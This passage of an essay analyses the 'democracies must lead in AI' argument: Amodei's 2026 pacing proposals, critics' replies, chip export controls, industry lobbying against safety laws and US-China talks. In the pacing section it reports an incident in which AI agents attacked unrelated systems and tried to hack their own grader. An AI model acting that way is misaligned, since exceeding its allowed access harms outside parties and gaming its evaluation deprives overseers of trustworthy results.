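Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, extends the argument to the risk of war. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A big American lead that Washington sees as a safety margin could therefore give Beijing a reason to act quickly. Bauschard also notices a contradiction in the case for a lead. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet when he discusses China he assumes that it will obey whichever state owns it.

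Parts of this argument are hard to test. Beijing set its 2030 target before the chip controls, so American talk did not create its ambition. But its plans still favour using AI rather than building superintelligence. China has only partly joined the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, which makes American statements about that race matter more.

### The call for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei decided that spending on safety was no longer enough. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been progressing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked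 computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He said similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee, to check that they keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
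2. Companies in democracies, with help from their governments, agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that the steps need not happen strictly in this order. Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and also promised to bring in evaluators, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was more skeptical. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze the rankings would benefit whichever company was ahead, which is a good reason for governments to set the pace.

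The plan relies heavily on the lead over China. According to Bauschard, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei also thinks even an extra year or two for alignment would greatly reduce the risk. The lead is shorter than that. Chhabra of Anthropic put it at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, and thought it might be around 18 months if Chinese companies could not distil American models. Among public models, the best Chinese one was about three months behind in December. American companies could therefore use up their entire lead and still not get the year Amodei wants for alignment.

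Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, thinks the shortfall is far bigger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would restart and go as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland also fears a Chinese victory, but he would plan around it only if talks failed, while Amodei builds it into his plan from the start.

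In November Amodei went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include a speed limit on AI that builds AI, to stop the process from running without people. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In December he said he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

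### Does slowing down help China?

President Trump answered the September essay by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees, and thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks pacing threatens both. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so rules requiring owners to be able to withdraw their models would stop American companies from offering open-weight ones. Meanwhile, people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. This is a real loss of influence, although popularity among developers gives a country far less power than it would need to overrun others.

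The worry about superintelligence is harder to dismiss. Two 60-day waits would use up a three-month lead if Chinese laboratories didn't also wait and American companies made no other progress. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points to a tension in the opposite position. A slowdown needs China's agreement only if China could otherwise overtake the United States, yet some people who say that agreement is necessary also argue that China cannot catch up. If chips are China's bottleneck, America can wait longer without losing its lead than the gap between public models suggests.

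Amodei may also have made his own third step harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, 2026), the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci would stress what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they limited nuclear weapons. He cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, but concedes that the study tested the public and not political leaders. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, more rudely accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

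China's foreign ministry dismissed the September proposals as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute that reaction partly to Beijing's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. They think Beijing may change its mind when Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. If they are right about the opposition, politer language would help only a little while the chip controls remain. Amodei wants to keep the controls during any talks, so he is asking Beijing to cooperate with a country that is openly trying to keep it behind.

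Leicht and Singer warn that the science of verification is young, and nobody yet knows which checks are technically possible. Starting at home would let evaluators inside American companies develop methods that an agreement with China would later need. But the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that governance of risks on this scale must extend beyond one coalition. It calls for the United Nations to start work on verification before the next big jump in capability, drawing on arms-control methods designed for rivals who distrust each other.

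### Which problem comes first?

Amodei's September plan keeps premise 6 as a limit, since the size of the lead determines how cautious democracies can be. Whether the lead should come before caution depends on how likely people are to keep control of AI and how bad it would be if China won. In the racing model, p is the probability that America wins, s is the probability that the winner's AI works as intended, whoever wins, and e is how bad a Chinese win would be for America. From America's point of view, the expected value of the race is s[1 − e(1 − p)].

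If s = 0.95 and p = 0.7, raising America's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth more than raising safety by one point only if e is above 0.8, meaning that a Chinese victory would be more than 80% as bad as a disaster. If s is only 0.5, the point of safety is worth more at every level of enmity in the model. An s of 0.95 is not absurd, since Smith cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Tegmark would put s far lower. People who agree about the Chinese government can therefore disagree about premise 6 if they disagree about alignment.

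The calculation assumes that a point of each is equally hard to gain and that both countries would be equally careful. If Chinese laboratories are more reckless, an American win also makes AI safer, which strengthens premise 6. The premise is weaker if the effort to stay ahead makes everyone less careful.

Someone can also want America to win most of the competition and still put control first. Beall (2025) told Congress that he expected the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to talks with Beijing on superintelligence alone, and to a deal if the two sides could find a way to verify it.

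## How governments and companies have used the framing

The belief that democracies must lead in AI is compatible with opposite policies. Americans who hold it have argued both for and against selling chips to China, and both for blocking safety laws and for allowing them. They disagree because they rely on different premises, and some of them mean different things by a lead.

| Policy | Who argued for it | Premise it relies on most |
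|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | Biden administration officials; Dario Amodei | A lead gives a decisive advantage (1); for Amodei, it also buys safety (5) |
| Sell American AI technology to the world | David Sacks, as White House AI adviser; the chipmaker Nvidia | China could take the lead (3), measured in customers |
| Avoid new AI safety laws | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; a group funded by Meta | Who leads comes before other questions (6) |
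| Help AI companies with contracts, data centres and looser copyright | OpenAI; military suppliers | China could take the lead (3), and democracies would use it better (4) |

### Keeping chips from China

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The NSCAI had asked for tighter controls on that equipment a year earlier. Transformer names several people who moved from research institutes into government and worked on the policy, including Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic.

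Controls like these have loopholes, as Amodei explained in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. The 2022 rule capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made the H800, which complied by exchanging data more slowly. Chinese companies bought it until a 2023 rule closed the loophole. Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could train models in ways that worked around the slower connections.

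Amodei wanted the controls to keep a company like DeepSeek from getting a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought DeepSeek had about 50,000, some of them probably smuggled, and he never expected the controls to stop it altogether.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. In 2025 Amodei was less worried about this than about chips reaching China, because the United States can cut off rented access at once, whereas chips in China can train one model after another. He still wanted to stop large-scale renting, because a developer that loses access keeps any model it has already trained.

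On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a Morrison Foerster client note, explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt.

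Congress may soon go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
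- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by foreign suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

Congressional leaders expected to publish the text of the defence bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it.

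Politicians can support these bills without believing that a lead in AI gives a decisive advantage. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott says "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also backs all three bills, but she wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home, which is hard to reconcile with making the lead the top priority. She supports the controls so that the Chinese military cannot use American technology against Americans. That argument is much easier to make, and it holds even if a lead of a few months makes no decisive difference.

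AI companies have used the framing to argue for specific policies. Sam Altman's 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian alternative, and called for more investment in security and infrastructure. Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", published the same year, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, partly by limiting adversaries' access to chips. In March 2025, OpenAI also used the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI in its proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, which included federal preemption of state AI laws and permission to train models on copyrighted material.

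### Selling to the world

The Trump administration kept the idea of a race with China but changed what counted as winning. Sacks said the United States wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If Krishnan is right, there is no decisive advantage to protect for now, and the main effect of Nvidia not selling a chip is that it loses a customer.

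The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 applied this view. According to Transformer, the plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and proposes winning it through wide adoption of American technology. It also calls for faster data centre construction, fewer regulatory barriers and quicker government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

Huang extends the argument to China itself. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his reasoning that Chinese developers will come to depend on American technology if American companies can sell it there, and that shutting those companies out would leave the home market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and give them a strong incentive to improve. Huang has valued that market at $50 billion. Around the start of 2026 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200,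 a powerful chip one generation behind Blackwell. Nvidia stopped shipping it in November, during the days Huang was out of his job.

Amodei granted part of this, telling ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, which would make what happens in 15 years "almost irrelevant". He thought Huawei's chips were unlikely to come anywhere near American ones soon, partly because the United States also restricts chipmaking machines.

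The two men disagree more about when powerful AI will arrive than about China. Krishnan's "proven wrong" looks weaker now that AI is speeding up its own development, which favours Amodei. Dependence is also a weak form of control, because a Chinese company that relies on Nvidia for its next chips can still use the ones it has to train a rival to American models. But Huang's argument looks better the longer powerful AI takes, because if progress stalls before a lead becomes decisive, export controls will have encouraged a Chinese chip industry and gained little in return.

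The two policies ought to be compatible outside China. In its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised both to promote American technology worldwide and to keep sensitive technology from being misused. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI in general.) But Sacks wants to win customers in countries like Brazil and Indonesia, and buyers there now need a licence that buyers in many other countries don't.

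Nvidia has changed its position as the politics have changed. In September it was lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By the end of November it was promising to support limits set by Congress. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored an earlier chip bill, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting that bill.

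### Blocking safety laws

Technology companies have cited competition with China as an argument against regulation since well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI".

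Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. His stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the argument about competition with China does not fully explain the veto.

The campaign then moved to other states and to elections. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China an opening. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also set up two political action committees.

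Amodei wants regulation, but he told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct": if the United States slows down and does nothing else, China will jump ahead. He rejects the conclusion because a country can also stay ahead by holding its rival back. Export controls do this and make room for safety rules at home, whereas speeding up leaves less time for care. Like Aschenbrenner, he imagined using six months of a two-year lead for safety, though he admitted that the plan "may be futile".

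Amodei also pointed out that one law can bind every American company, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all take the same precautions without fearing that the others will skip them. No authority can bind both the United States and China, and he compared their relations to Hobbes's state of anarchy. His point about domestic law is a good reply to the claim that all regulation is unilateral disarmament, because much of the pressure on an American company comes from other American companies.

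The campaign against SB 1047 also needed to estimate how long the law would delay AI developers, which its slogan about China did not do. Developers can keep working on the next model while they test a finished one. If testing delays a release by three weeks, the lead in publicly released models shrinks by at most three weeks. That is worth worrying about when the lead is three months, but it doesn't mean that every safety test gives China a significant advantage. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is more reasonable, but it is an argument for a single national law, which Amodei would welcome.

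### Helping the companies

According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". China's published AI plan from that year offers little support for Altman's claim, since it included nothing like a Manhattan Project.

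OpenAI made a broader request in March 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cites beating China as the reason for building data centres faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright restrictions on training data. The submission contrasts "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with an authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party, much as Altman had in the Washington Post.

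The goal of leading supports some of these requests better than others. More data centres would plainly help, since compute limits how many models a country can train and run. The case for the copyright request is less clear. Competition with China might justify letting American companies train on every book that Chinese companies use, but the government could still require them to pay authors.

Military suppliers have used the same argument. Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

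Transformer's article draws on a then-forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. It traces the race story through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and reports that companies used it to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. This is good evidence of who made the argument and what they wanted, but much weaker evidence that the argument changed government decisions, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI and might have spent the money anyway.

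Many of the people using this framing stand to gain from it. That affects how far to trust them, particularly when they describe secret Chinese programmes that nobody else can check, but it doesn't show that their premises are false. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, and Anthropic profits when its Chinese competitors can't get them. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, the arguments for selling the chips and for banning them would both fail. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing his essays, and it invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He may have written the essays to make money, or he may have believed them and invested accordingly. Critics have ties as well. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

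### Does the framing block talks?

At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Transformer cites these as signs that framing AI as a race undermines cooperation, and they do suggest that the framing makes cooperation politically risky on both sides.

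Yet within months Bessent was negotiating with China about AI. Trump, who has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, hosted Xi Jinping at the White House in late September 2026. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

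The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that Trump meant to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the issues the leaders left unresolved.

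Rivals can easily talk about accidents while still trying to win. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. Limits on AI are harder to reconcile with trying to win, because they raise Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating. The September agreement fits this pattern, since it sets up a channel for accidents but doesn't limit development. The framing is probably not the only reason for the lack of limits. Trump didn't want more regulation at home either, and Amodei had heard that American officials who raised AI safety with China in earlier talks found little interest there. Beijing also objects to the chip controls themselves, and denounced the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

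In 2025, Amodei had modest expectations of diplomacy. He imagined agreements that might make things 10% safer, and said governments should "absolutely seize that 10%". He thought bigger agreements would require compelling evidence that AI endangered every country, and he told people who wanted a pause that finding that evidence should be their first task.
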